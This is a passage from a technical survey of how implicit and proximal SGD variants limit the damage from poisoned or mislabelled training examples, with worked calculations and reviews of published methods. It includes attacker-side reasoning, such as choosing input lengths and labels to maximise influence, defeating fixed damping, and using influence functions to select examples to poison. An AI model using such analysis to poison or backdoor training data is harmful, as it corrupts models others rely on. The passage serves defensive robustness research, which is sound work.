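| Learning rate | Bad example has an extreme input (x = 10, y = −30) | Bad example has an extreme label (x = 1, y = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 5.97 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 5.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 5.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 5.97 |
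| Decaying to zero | −0.02 | 5.97 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights remove most of the damage from the extreme input, which ruins the ordinary least-squares estimate. They don't reduce the damage from the extreme label, because that example's input is the same as the other examples' inputs. As the learning rate falls, every weight approaches 1 and the protection disappears.

Statisticians have long used weights that depend only on the inputs, in Mallows-type estimators. Those estimators normally also use a loss that limits the effect of large residuals, which the implicit update does not provide. This difference fits an older result by Slock (1993), cited by Toulis and Airoldi, that the normalised least-mean-squares filter is robust to excessive noise in the input.

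An attacker who knows how examples are weighted would avoid very long inputs. For a given residual, an example's weighted gradient is largest when ‖x‖ = 1/√γ, or about 3.2 at a learning rate of γ = 0.1. The attacker can pair an input of that length with an enormous label. But if the trainer rejects labels outside a known range, the influence is bounded for every remaining combination of input and label.

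A constant rate also keeps the parameter fluctuating. When all inputs are 1, its variance around its long-run average is γ/(2 + γ) times the variance of the label noise, or a third of it at γ = 1. Single examples can cause larger swings. In the row for 0.1, a visit to the poisoned input moves w from around 2.45 to about −2.5, and ordinary examples then gradually pull it back. A trainer who stops just after that visit gets a very poor model, so the protection depends on averaging the parameters over many steps.

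### Logistic regression

For logistic regression, an exact implicit step has a length limit that holds for every possible example. The labels are 0 and 1, so only the input can be extreme. Consider an input of length R with label 1. Let m be the distance the parameters must move along the input to bring the model's score to zero, where it gives both labels equal probability. If the model already favours label 1, m is negative. The length L of the implicit step then satisfies

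L = γR / (1 + exp(R(L − m)))

If L is greater than m, multiply both sides by L − m and write u for R(L − m). The right-hand side becomes γu/(1 + eᵘ), which is never more than 0.279γ. It follows that

L ≤ m + 0.53√γ

when m is positive, and L ≤ 0.53√γ when it is not. If L is not greater than m, the limit holds trivially. By symmetry, the same applies to label 0. Since m cannot exceed the length of the current parameter vector, no example can cause a step longer than ‖θ₀‖ + 0.53√γ.

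Suppose the parameter vector has length 1, γ is 0.1, and the attacker chooses an input that points in the opposite direction, with label 1. For inputs of length 10, 100 and 1,000, the explicit steps have lengths of about 1, 10 and 100, and the implicit steps 0.84, 1.02 and 1.00.

This is a real limit, but a step of length 1 directly against parameters of length 1 takes them almost to zero, so one poisoned example can erase what a logistic model has learned. The explicit step on the input of length 100 would be worse, because it would make the model confidently predict the opposite of what it had learned.

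At a constant learning rate γ, the limit on the step also gives approximately bounded influence. This is approximate because the update is no longer linear in the parameters, so their long-run average is not exactly the point θ̄ where the average update is zero. At θ̄, the effective gradient of an example is the step divided by γ, which is at most (‖θ̄‖ + 0.53√γ)/γ. This limit grows without bound as γ approaches zero, where influence becomes unbounded, as in ordinary logistic regression.

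### The smoothed loss

The Moreau envelope explains these results together. Moreau introduced it in 1965 to handle functions with corners, according to *On the Convergence of FedProx with Extrapolation and Inexact Prox* (2024). The envelope of a loss ℓ, with parameter γ, is

ℓ_γ(θ₀) = the minimum over θ of ℓ(θ) + ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2γ)

The expression being minimised is the one that defines the implicit update. The update takes the θ at which the minimum occurs, and the envelope takes the value there. *A Unified Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Optimization Methods* (2022) gives the envelope's gradient as (θ₀ − θ₁)/γ, where θ₁ is the minimising point. Rearranged, this says that

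θ₁ = θ₀ − γ∇ℓ_γ(θ₀)

An implicit step on the original loss is therefore an explicit step on the smoothed loss, with the same learning rate γ. *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this equivalence to derive convergence rates for implicit SGD from those for explicit SGD. The equivalence also explains why the step size is stable for a convex loss. The smoothed loss then has curvature at most 1/γ, so the learning rate times the curvature is at most 1, below the stability threshold of 2.

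Implicit SGD at a constant learning rate smooths each example's loss separately and minimises the average of the smoothed losses. This average generally differs from the original objective, which is why the estimate changes. *Exact Theory and Optimal Stepsizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the smoothed function, or envelope, approaches the original as its parameter falls to zero. In implicit SGD that parameter is the learning rate, so the smoothing disappears as the rate decays to zero.

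Whether smoothing limits the influence of a label depends on the shape of the loss. For a single parameter and an input of 1, the smoothed version of the squared loss ½r² is ½r²/(1 + γ). This is still quadratic, so its slope still grows with the residual. The smoothed version of the absolute loss |r| is

- r²/(2γ) when |r| is at most γ
- |r| − γ/2 when |r| is larger.

Up to a constant factor, this is the loss Huber proposed in 1964 for robust estimation. It is quadratic near zero and has a constant slope further out, so an extreme label has no more effect on the update than a moderately wrong one. The absolute loss already had that property before smoothing. On the mistyped label of 300, the implicit step moved w by 27.2 with squared loss, whereas the implicit and explicit steps would both move it by 0.1 with absolute loss.

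For a general input, the implicit step on the absolute loss has length γ‖x‖ or |r|/‖x‖, whichever is smaller. Neither an extreme label nor an extreme input can make the step large on its own. But an attacker can make it exceed any limit by choosing an input with a large norm and a label that is much larger still.

| Loss | Influence with explicit SGD, or with a decaying rate | Influence with implicit SGD at a constant rate |
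|---|---|---|
| Squared | Unlimited for extreme labels and for extreme inputs | Limited for extreme inputs with a fixed label, but unlimited for extreme labels |
| Absolute or Huber | Limited for extreme labels, but unlimited for extreme inputs | Limited if only one of the two is extreme, but unlimited if both are |
| Logistic | Limited for wrong labels, but unlimited for extreme inputs | Limited for every example |

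### Changing the loss

Most methods with bounded influence get it from the loss. Toulis and Airoldi also approach robust estimation this way, noting that a suitable loss can reduce the influence of outliers. They ran implicit SGD on a robust estimation problem with 1,000 examples, 200 parameters and about 5% of the labels replaced by the value 10, and the error fell steadily to the best level attainable. Tan and Bellec (2024), in *Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression*, handle extreme noise with losses that have a bounded slope, such as the Huber loss. The proximal step in their title deals only with a separate penalty term.

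Explicit SGD can be enough if the loss is robust. Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, studied the absolute loss, for which each update uses the residual's sign but not its size. They proved that when the parameters are averaged over the run, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. The rate depends on how common the outliers are but not on how large they are, and the method tolerates any share of outliers below 100%. In their experiments, Huber's loss was no faster and needed an extra setting.

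The theorem can tolerate more than 50% corruption, above the median's breakdown point, because it assumes a much weaker attacker. The corruption affects only labels and must be independent of the inputs, which are normally distributed around zero. Corrupted examples therefore push the parameters in directions that cancel on average. A poisoner would choose labels to match the inputs so that the pushes add up. Pesme and Flammarion acknowledge that no method can recover the parameters exactly if the attacker can inspect the data before corrupting it.

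Classification has similar results. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, describe earlier work showing that a loss equal to 1 minus the probability of the given label tolerates any share of wrong labels below 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes (90% for ten classes). They object that such results require assumptions about how the errors are distributed and ignore the limited size of real datasets. By the same standard, squared error tolerates any outliers that average to zero, although a single outlier can badly distort a fit to a finite dataset.

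Talak and colleagues show that many robust losses are equivalent to the original loss with a weight on each example. Their algorithm alternates between training on the weighted loss and updating the weights, which it treats as probabilities that the examples are sound. It reconstructed a three-dimensional scene after the researchers corrupted 80% of the training pixels.

These weights depend on how badly the model fits an example. The Geman–McClure loss, for example, multiplies an example's gradient by 1/(1 + ℓ/c)², where ℓ is the original loss and c is a tunable constant. An example whose loss is ten times c keeps less than 1% of its gradient. The implicit update would give that example its usual weight if its input were ordinary. But the robust loss also gives little weight to correct examples that the model has not yet learned.

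### Filtering examples

Another approach is to exclude suspicious examples from the update. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) propose such a filter in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At each step, their method draws k examples at random, keeps the fraction q with the lowest current losses, and takes an ordinary explicit step on one of these, chosen at random. No example is permanently excluded, since the losses change as the model learns.

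Setting q to 1 gives ordinary SGD. Keeping only the example with the lowest loss gives an older method, min-k-loss SGD, which often stalls because it keeps choosing examples the model already fits. In tests on polynomial regression, logistic regression and a related classifier, intermediate values of q often did better than both extremes, and the best values were often close to the true share of clean data.

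Haddock and colleagues' main theorem guarantees fast convergence to the clean solution without any assumption about how the outliers arose. If the dataset contains s outliers and each step computes k losses, both qk and k − qk must exceed s. With 100 outliers, k must therefore exceed 200 when q = 0.5 and 1,000 when q = 0.9. Every clean example must also have zero loss at the clean solution, so the theorem doesn't cover noisy labels. For smaller samples, they give a weaker guarantee that depends on the chance of selecting an outlier.

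The filter doesn't need to catch every outlier, because any outlier it accepts has a loss no higher than that of some clean examples in the sample. Under the theorem's assumptions, a low loss implies a short gradient. If the loss is never negative and its curvature never exceeds C, an example with loss ℓ has a gradient of length at most √(2Cℓ).

That limit is weak for an example with very high curvature, so an implicit update could help there. The length of an implicit step is at most √(2γℓ), whatever the curvature. Rejecting examples with losses above a threshold τ and then using implicit updates would limit every step to √(2γτ). This combination is a suggestion based on the two bounds, not a published method. It would not stop poisoned examples that the model already fits well.

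Other defences use gradients instead of losses. Some replace the average gradient with a median or a trimmed mean. Per-example clipping also amounts to estimating a median in simple cases. In high dimensions, treating each coordinate separately misses poison that lies along a diagonal direction. Zhao describes algorithms that instead search for directions in which the data vary suspiciously and remove the most extreme points along them.

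### Estimating influence in neural networks

Researchers also use the influence function to trace a trained network's errors to particular training examples. The formula that Zhao gives for the effect of a training example z on the loss for a test example is

−∇ℓ(test example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

with both gradients and the curvature H taken at the trained parameters. The last two factors estimate how the parameters would shift if z had slightly more weight. The first converts that shift into a change in the test loss, so the formula covers behaviour on a chosen input as well as distance in parameter space. Attackers can use it too. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that use influence functions to find the training examples most worth altering.

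The formula describes only a small change in an example's weight in the loss, and removing an example can be a large change. In the model with 99 ordinary examples and the poison at x = 10, least squares gives w = −0.02. The influence function predicts that removing the poison would raise w by 1.50, but the true increase is 3.02. The prediction is too small because the poison supplies about half of the total curvature, and the formula does not subtract that curvature when the poison is removed.

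Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that such underestimates are common, even in logistic regression, when a model has at least about as many parameters as examples. They propose a correction that adds little computation, and describe a simple class of poisons that ordinary influence functions would miss but the corrected version would detect.

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because their losses are not convex and retraining without an example may lead to quite different parameters. *Delta-Influence* (2024) found that directly applying state-of-the-art influence functions failed to identify the poisoned examples in deep networks. A low influence score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that an example did little harm, since the example may already have helped shape the parameters at which the score is calculated.

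## Approximating the implicit update in neural networks

In a generalised linear model, the gradient on an example always points along the input, so finding the exact implicit step takes only a short search for its length. In a neural network, each layer's gradient depends on the other layers, so its direction changes as the parameters change, and finding the exact step requires searching over all the parameters at once.

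Newton's method would do this by repeatedly solving a linear system with the matrix I + γH. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with its 375 billion parameters, H would have about 10²³ entries. Hessian-free methods avoid storing the matrix, but each step takes much more computation than an ordinary one. Another option is to run an ordinary optimiser on the example's loss plus the distance penalty. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes a version of this in which every update is an optimisation problem. This version also stores extra variables for each example, which take up more memory as the network gets deeper. To shrink each example's step separately in a batch of 4,096 sequences, a trainer would have to solve 4,096 such optimisation problems.

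Practical methods therefore replace the loss with a simpler function that is quick to minimise. To work as a defence, this function must still curve upwards where a poisoned example would otherwise cause a long step, but several of the functions in use do not. The published tests measure step-size stability, usually by comparing training loss or accuracy across learning rates, and none includes poisoned examples.

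### One layer at a time

In *Robust Implicit Backpropagation*, Fagan and Iyengar (2018) presented what they believed was the first use of implicit SGD to train neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, works backwards from the loss through the layers. Their version updates each layer as if the others were fixed, and replaces everything above that layer with a linear approximation. This reduces the update to a separate one-dimensional problem for each unit in the layer, and the solution has an exact formula for several common types of unit.

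A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a lower output would reduce the loss, an explicit step can push the unit's input far below zero, whereas the implicit step stops at zero, where lowering the input further no longer changes the output.

This approximation drops the interactions between layers and the curvature of everything above the current layer, including the loss. Dropping the loss's curvature matters most for mislabelled examples. Many classifiers end in a linear layer that feeds directly into the loss. The approximation has no curvature for that layer, so the formula gives the explicit step, apart from any weight decay (a standard pull towards smaller parameters). The shrinkage comes from the units inside the network, so a badly wrong label does not shrink the final layer's step.

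Fagan and Iyengar tested the method on handwritten digits and on music prediction. It began to diverge at learning rates 20% to 200% higher than ordinary backpropagation did. They counted a method as diverging when its average loss passed the midpoint between ordinary backpropagation's best and worst results. This gain is useful but well short of the exact update's, which is stable at any learning rate on convex losses. At low learning rates the two methods performed almost identically. On 121 small classification datasets, the implicit version was only 0.13% more accurate on average.

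Fagan and Iyengar also compared their implicit version of backpropagation with gradient clipping, a common remedy for the sudden large gradients that occur in recurrent networks (which process sequences one element at a time). Clipping improved ordinary backpropagation at high learning rates in seven of nine music experiments, but improved the implicit version in only two. The implicit version without clipping did at least as well as ordinary backpropagation with clipping in eight of the nine. For a network trained to reconstruct digits, however, ordinary backpropagation did better than the implicit version when both used clipping. Fagan and Iyengar calculated that their method should add at most 12% to the running time in these experiments, but their basic implementation added between 16% and 216%.

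*Proximal Backpropagation*, by Frerix, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2017), keeps a different part of the implicit update. A backward pass gives each layer a target output, and an implicit step then adjusts the layer's weights to bring its output closer to that target. This step is a linear regression, so it can be solved exactly, and it shrinks most along directions in which the layer's inputs are large. Curvature along these directions reached 6.7 million in the first layer of a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, so explicit steps on that layer's regression are guaranteed to converge only at learning rates below 0.0000003. According to the paper, however, instability in these substeps need not make ordinary training unstable.

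The implicit step on the usual classification loss has no simple formula, so Frerix and colleagues use an explicit step for that loss. The error from a wrong label therefore enters the targets without shrinkage, and only its later effect on the weights below is damped. They also update the variables in a single pass, whereas an exact step would solve for them together, and they note that the resulting direction may not reduce the loss.

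Tests on a network that reconstructs handwritten digits covered step sizes from 0.000001 to 10 and four ways of setting the initial weights. Making more of the update implicit widened the range of step sizes that reduced the loss. The fastest version, however, used implicit steps only for the weights. A fully connected network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 56% test accuracy, compared with 54% to 57% for ordinary SGD, so the main gain was in training speed.

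### Predictive coding

A third approximation, inference learning, comes from neuroscience. It is the algorithm that usually trains models based on predictive coding, a theory of how brains learn. Given an example, the network first adjusts the activity of its units so that the output moves towards the label while each layer still roughly predicts the next. It then changes the weights so that the same input would produce the adjusted activity.

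Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, prove that this procedure is equivalent to implicit SGD when each update uses one example and the terms in the activity adjustment have particular coefficients. In practice they approximate the adjustment with 25 gradient steps, or 12 in a faster version. Each step changes a few thousand unit activities instead of millions of weights, so this approach takes less computation than solving for the weights directly.

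After one pass through CIFAR-10 with single-example updates, the version closest to implicit SGD had an accuracy between 33% and 38% at every learning rate from 0.01 to 100. Ordinary backpropagation reached 35% at 0.01 but less than 12% at 0.1 (guessing gives 10%). As a control, Alonso and colleagues gave backpropagation the same normalised weight updates. Its accuracy still fell to about 13% at a learning rate of 1, so normalisation explains only part of the stability.

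Unusually, the learning rate in this version sets how far the network's output should move towards the label, and at very high rates the target is the label itself. The network is then stable because it makes only the changes needed to fit each example, but it fits poisoned examples too. The theory is also looser for mini-batches. With 64 examples per update and much longer training, the method reached 50%, against 57% for ordinary backpropagation.

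### Curvature from a single example

The approximations so far simplify the network's structure. A more direct approach keeps the formula (I + γH)⁻¹ × explicit step but replaces H with a substitute that takes less computation. Polson and Sokolov describe taking one such Newton step per data point, and attribute "unconditional stability" to the shrinkage it provides.

Korbit and Zanon (2024), in *Incremental Gauss-Newton Descent for Machine Learning*, show that this is easy for a network with one numerical output and a batch of one. Write f for the output, j for the gradient of f with respect to the parameters, and ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to f. The example's gradient is ℓ′j, and its Hessian is

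H = ℓ″jjᵀ + ℓ′ × (Hessian of f)

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second. What remains has curvature in only one direction, j, which is also the direction of the gradient. The linear system therefore reduces to a division:

Gauss-Newton step = explicit step / (1 + γℓ″‖j‖²)

This is the formula for linear regression with j in place of the input x and ℓ″ in place of 1. It follows from the paper's more general formula when the damping constant, which keeps the denominator away from zero, is 1/γ. The paper uses much lighter damping and a separate learning rate, so its steps are closer to full Newton steps.

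Korbit and Zanon tested the method with single-example updates on two regression and two classification tasks, and it beat ordinary SGD on all four. On film reviews, for example, its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 65.8% for SGD and 78.6% for Adam, a widely used optimiser. In another test, they multiplied the input features of a simple game by random integers between −10,000 and 10,000. At a learning rate of 1, an ordinary learner failed but the normalised one remained stable. This is good evidence that normalisation protects against large inputs, which was also the strength of the implicit update in linear regression.

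The simple division applies only to one example with one output. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so its Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature in many directions even for one prediction.

### Methods that use the value of the loss

Another family of methods ignores second derivatives and relies on the fact that most losses cannot be negative. The explicit update follows the tangent to the loss, which soon drops below zero on a steep example. Asi and Duchi (2018), in *Stochastic (Approximate) Proximal Point Methods*, cut the tangent off at the lowest value the loss can take, usually zero. Minimising this truncated model plus the distance penalty gives

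truncated step = −(the smaller of γ and ℓ/‖g‖²) × g

where g is the example's gradient and ℓ its current loss. The step goes no further than the point where the tangent reaches zero. Other researchers call this the stochastic Polyak step.

Orvieto and Xiao (2024), in *An Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Method with Non-negative Gauss-Newton Stepsizes*, reach a smoother version, NGN. They write the loss as the square of its own square root, take the tangent to the root, and square the result. The approximation is then a parabola that touches zero and never goes below it. Adding the distance penalty and minimising gives

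NGN step = explicit step / (1 + γ‖g‖²/(2ℓ))

With squared loss, ‖g‖²/(2ℓ) equals ‖j‖², so NGN takes the same step as Gauss-Newton, which in linear regression is the exact implicit step. For other losses the methods differ. If no example's curvature exceeds L, NGN's effective learning rate lies between γ/(1 + γL) and γ. Orvieto and Xiao prove that NGN never diverges on smooth convex losses, for any γ.

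Both methods also have a step bound that needs no convexity. The truncated step's length is the smaller of γ‖g‖ and ℓ/‖g‖, and the smaller of two positive numbers cannot exceed the square root of their product. The NGN step is longest when ‖g‖² = 2ℓ/γ. Therefore

truncated step ≤ √(γℓ)

NGN step ≤ √(γℓ/2)

These bounds come from simple algebra rather than published results. The limit √(γℓ) required a convex loss for the exact implicit step, but the loss-value methods meet it in any network if the trainer applies them to each example separately. The tests instead use the loss and gradient of a whole mini-batch, which gives no such limit for individual examples. Applying the methods to each example requires the norm of its gradient, which ordinary batch training does not compute.

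*The importance of better models in stochastic optimization* (Asi and Duchi, 2019) tested the truncated method on two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other trained to recognise dog breeds. The method's best accuracy hardly changed for initial step sizes of 0.1 or more, while ordinary SGD did well only in a narrow range. Adam worked over a fairly wide range on CIFAR-10 but was extremely sensitive to step size on the dog-breed task. Orvieto and Xiao found that NGN was less sensitive to its settings than SGD or the truncated method, and in their tests it reduced training loss better than Adam.

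### The stability index

These results have a common explanation in Schaipp, Gower and Taylor (2026), *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization*. Each method minimises some model of the loss plus the distance penalty. The stability index is the amount by which this total falls in one update:

index = (loss before the step) − (modelled loss after the step) − ‖step‖²/(2γ)

For convex losses that satisfy the paper's conditions, and a constant learning rate, the average excess loss over T steps is at most

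D²/(2γT) + average index

where D is the starting distance from the optimum. Raising the learning rate shrinks the first term, so any harm has to come from the second. The index is γ‖g‖²/2 for the explicit update, which grows in proportion to γ without limit. For the truncated, NGN and exact implicit updates it never exceeds the example's current loss when that loss cannot be negative. For convex losses it is also never larger than the explicit update's index at the same point.

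Schaipp and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with learning rates from 0.01 to 100. Explicit SGD began to deteriorate at a rate of about 1, while the truncated method and NGN worked well up to about 10. The theoretical bound followed the same pattern, although it does not apply to non-convex losses. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps was a simpler way to close part of the gap, and let SGD tolerate rates about ten times higher. The researchers did not run the exact implicit update on the network, but in a small linear regression, that update and the truncated method both did reasonably well at rates up to 100, whereas SGD failed from about 0.03.

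Adding noise to the regression labels reduced the advantage of the truncated and exact implicit methods, as the theory predicts. A noisy label may be easy to fit on its own but not together with all the others, so the loss on some examples stays high, and so does the cap on the index. Poisoned labels that contradict clean ones would have the same effect. The bound also concerns excess loss relative to the best fit to the training data, including any poison, so a method with a low index may simply be better at reaching that fit.

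### A confidently mislabelled example

A single logistic example shows how much the approximations can differ. It uses the earlier case of a flipped label, with an input of length 10 and a starting score of −10, but with γ raised from 0.1 to 1. The margin is the score, with its sign chosen so that positive values favour the given label.

| Update | Length of step | New margin | New probability of the given label |
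|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.0 | 90 | almost 100% |
| One-step curvature approximation | 9.95 | 89.5 | almost 100% |
| Exact implicit | 1.20 | 2.0 | 88% |
| NGN | 1.67 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| Truncated | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

The exact implicit step is about an eighth as long as the explicit one, but the curvature approximation shortens the explicit step by only 0.5%. This is because the loss is almost straight where the model is confidently wrong. Its curvature is p(1 − p) for a predicted probability p, which is only 0.000045 at the starting point. The loss bends sharply around a margin of zero, but that is ten units away. Polson and Sokolov's "unconditional stability" therefore can't mean that a one-step approximation limits every step.

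The loss-value methods do much better because the loss is still informative where the curvature is not. The loss is about 10 and falls by about 1 for each unit of margin, so its tangent reaches zero after a move of 10, which is where the truncated method stops. NGN moves somewhat further than the exact step but less than 20% as far as the explicit one. The methods fall into the same two groups by stability index, which is about 50 for the explicit update and the curvature approximation and between 8 and 10 for the other three.

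Korbit and Zanon add a small constant to the curvature to deal with confident predictions. With their setting of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1, their method also takes the margin to about 89.5. Without the constant, the new margin would be about 22,000, because their damping is so light that dividing by a tiny curvature produces an enormous step. Using the curvature's maximum value, 0.25, at every point would be safer and would give a new margin of −6.2. This would limit the poison's effect but also slow learning on correct examples that the model confidently gets wrong.

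The results in the table depend on a high learning rate, however. At the earlier γ = 0.1, the exact update shortened the step by just 16%, and the truncated method doesn't shorten it at all. The methods also shorten the step little or not at all when the error is much worse. If the margin were −100 and γ = 1, the truncated method would take the full explicit step, of length 10, and the exact step would be only 3% shorter.

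With squared loss, the loss-value methods do little to protect against a mistyped label. In the earlier example, where a label of 3 was entered as 300, NGN moves w by 27.2, the same as the exact implicit step, and the truncated method moves it by 29.9, the same as the explicit step.

### Losses that curve downward

The logistic regression loss is convex, so the curvature approximation can at worst fail to shrink the step. In a neural network, the approximation can also lengthen the step. One example is a network with two parameters, a and b, that predicts ab. Both start at 1, the label is 12, the loss is half the squared error and γ = 0.1.

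The explicit step raises each parameter by 1.1. The curvature along that direction is −9, so the factor 1/(1 + γh) is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The curvature approximation raises each parameter by 11 and the prediction to 144, far beyond the label. With a label of 14, the factor would be −10, and both parameters would move by 13 in the wrong direction.

The exact implicit update handles the label of 12 much better, raising each parameter by 1.46 and the prediction to 6.1. Its step is still longer than the explicit one, because the benefit of raising a grows as b rises. Even an exact solution therefore doesn't guarantee shrinkage in a network, although it satisfies the general step bound √(2γℓ).

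The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this danger because it has no negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the network's output. In the example, it keeps the term that contributes 2 to the curvature and drops the one that contributes −11, so the shrinkage factor becomes 1/1.2, or 0.83, and each parameter rises by 0.92.

But the dropped term is multiplied by ℓ′, which for squared loss is the size of the example's error. The Gauss-Newton factor stays at 0.83 however wrong the label is. With a label of 1,001, the Gauss-Newton step moves the prediction to about 7,100, while the exact implicit step moves it to 991. NGN gives the same result as Gauss-Newton, and the truncated method takes the full explicit step, which moves the prediction to 10,201. All these approximations treat the network as linear over the whole step, which is least accurate for the examples that cause the longest steps.

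For logistic loss, |ℓ′| cannot exceed 1, so a wrong label alone cannot make the dropped term arbitrarily large. But |ℓ′| is close to 1 exactly when the model is confidently wrong, and the retained term is then almost zero. On such an example, the Gauss-Newton step is close to the explicit one, while the full Hessian consists almost entirely of the dropped term, which can be negative.

Asi and Duchi's 2019 paper handles downward curvature by adding a quadratic term ρ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2 to the loss, with ρ large enough to make the total convex. This amounts to replacing the learning rate γ with γ/(1 + γρ), which shortens every step on that example. In the network with label 12, setting ρ = 9 makes the curvature approximation give the explicit step instead of a step ten times as long.

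ρ is hard to choose. Asi and Duchi show that it can be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the model's output, multiplied by the greatest curvature of the model. The slope of squared loss is unbounded, so an attacker can defeat any fixed ρ with a sufficiently wrong label. Logistic loss has a bounded slope, but the curvature of a deep network is hard to bound. Schaipp and colleagues' analysis of the exact implicit update similarly requires γ to be below 1/η, where η is the greatest downward curvature of any example's loss. Their limit on the index is also looser by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γη), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1/η.

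### Whether more inner iterations help

Repeating Newton's method to solve the implicit equation does not converge for the mislabelled logistic example. The first iteration moves the margin from −10 to 89.5. The loss is flat there, so only the distance penalty matters, and the second iteration returns the margin to −10. Later iterations alternate between these two values. Stopping after an odd number of iterations therefore gives almost the full explicit step, while stopping after an even number gives almost no step.

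Other inner methods do converge:

- **Gradient descent.** With inner steps a tenth of the outer learning rate, the margins are 0, 4.0, 2.8, 2.1, 1.98 and 1.99. Six gradients are enough.
- **Repeated tangents.** Asi and Duchi's 2018 paper describes a bundle method, which adds a tangent at each new endpoint and models the loss as the highest of them. The margins are 90, 0, 1.4, 2.5 and 1.9. The second is the truncated method's answer.
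- **Newton's method from the truncated endpoint.** Starting at a margin of 0, where the loss is strongly curved, the next three margins are 1.54, 1.93 and 1.99.

These are calculations for one convex example, not tests on a network, but they suggest that a poor starting point caused most of the trouble with Newton's method. The truncated step provides a better starting point and takes little extra computation.

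An attacker can also exploit a fixed number of iterations. If the mislabelled input had length 100 instead of 10, the exact implicit margin would be 6.4, but the same gradient descent would give a margin of about 580 after six iterations and would take about 40 to get close. For the bundle method, Asi and Duchi bound the number of iterations by a constant times the squared length of the gradient. The examples where an accurate solution matters most may therefore take the most iterations.

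The trainer can detect an unfinished solution by measuring the residual, the amount by which the two sides of the implicit equation differ. *IRON* (Leplat and Hildebrand, 2026) uses the residual to decide when to stop inner solves with Newton-type methods. For a convex loss, the residual is at least as large as the distance to the exact answer. In the logistic example with length 10, Newton's method alternates between two points, and the residual would be about 10 at both, so the check would catch the failure. The method in *IRON* takes implicit steps on the whole objective, with random noise added, and its theory assumes strong convexity. In a network, the implicit equation may have several solutions, and a small residual may belong to one that is not a minimum.

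Fagan and Iyengar provide the most direct evidence on inner iterations in a real network. On digit classification, they replaced their layer-wise approximation with 100 gradient steps on the full implicit problem, each at a tenth of the outer learning rate. This version performed best and was "remarkably robust to the learning rate", but it was about 100 times slower, which they called impractical. Running the extra iterations only on examples with unusually high losses or large gradients would take far less computation, but poisoned examples with ordinary losses and gradients would still get the faster update.

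## From one step to a full training run

Most of the calculations so far used one example per step. In practice, trainers take one step per batch, use an optimiser that rescales the step, and repeat this for thousands of batches. Each of these practices affects how far a poisoned example can move the model, often by more than the implicit update does. Except where a source is named, the calculations below are derivations for simple models, not published findings.

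### Implicit steps on a batch

The simplest implicit update for a batch treats the batch's average loss as if it were one example's loss. *Memory and Communication Efficient Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Minibatch-Prox* (2017) shows that the batch in this version can be arbitrarily large without slowing convergence.

An implicit update on a batch is a poor defence, because averaging divides each example's curvature by the batch size. Suppose a linear-regression model trains with γ = 0.1 on batches of 1,000, and a poisoned input has a squared length of 100. If every other input in the batch is at right angles to it, the batch's curvature in that direction is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The shrinkage factor is then 1/(1 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.99, compared with 1/11 for an update on the poisoned example alone. Averaging also reduces the poisoned example's weight to a thousandth, but it does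 the same in an explicit update, so the implicit update reduces the poison's effect by only a further 1%.

If other inputs overlap with the poisoned one, the batch's curvature is higher and the step shrinks more. But the shrinkage applies to everything in that direction, including the clean gradients, so the poison's share of the step stays the same.

In a large network, an example could plausibly have a direction that almost no other example shares. Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig (2021) point out in *VIVIT* that a batch's Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of one matrix per example, each with curvature in at most as many directions as the network has outputs. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, which fall into ten classes, therefore has curvature in at most 1,280 directions. By this measure, the loss is flat in all the other directions, of which a network can have millions.

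### Solving for each example first

The alternative is to solve the implicit equation separately for each example, from the same starting point, and then average the endpoints. Chadha, Cheng and Duchi (2021), in *Accelerated, Optimal, and Parallel*, call this iterate averaging. It preserves the full shrinkage, so the poison in the example above contributes 1/11 of what it would under an explicit update. It also preserves the step bound, since if no example can cause a step longer than b, none can contribute more than b/m in a batch of m examples.

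Chadha and colleagues consider this the naive approach and find that two others train more effectively. One adds up the losses and gradients of the whole batch and takes a single truncated step. The other cuts off each example's tangent at zero, averages the results, and minimises that average plus the distance penalty. When the examples' gradients are at right angles, their formulas give the following contributions for an example with loss ℓ and gradient g:

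iterate averaging: (the smaller of γ‖g‖ and ℓ/‖g‖) / m

average of truncated models: the smaller of γ‖g‖/m and ℓ/‖g‖

One example can move the model by at most √(γℓ)/m with iterate averaging and at most √(γℓ/m) with the second method. With 1,000 examples per batch, the second limit is about 32 times looser. If no other example contradicts it, iterate averaging moves at most a thousandth of the way towards fitting the example, while the second method can go all the way. Iterate averaging is therefore slow to learn both rare but correct examples and backdoors.

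Solving the implicit update exactly for every example would take a great deal of memory or time in a large model. After the first inner iteration, each example has its own copy of the parameters, so the hardware can no longer process the batch with one shared set of weights. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 750 gigabytes, so 4,096 copies, one for each sequence in a batch, would take up about 3 petabytes. A trainer could instead process the sequences one at a time and keep a running total, but this would lose most of the speed gained from batching.

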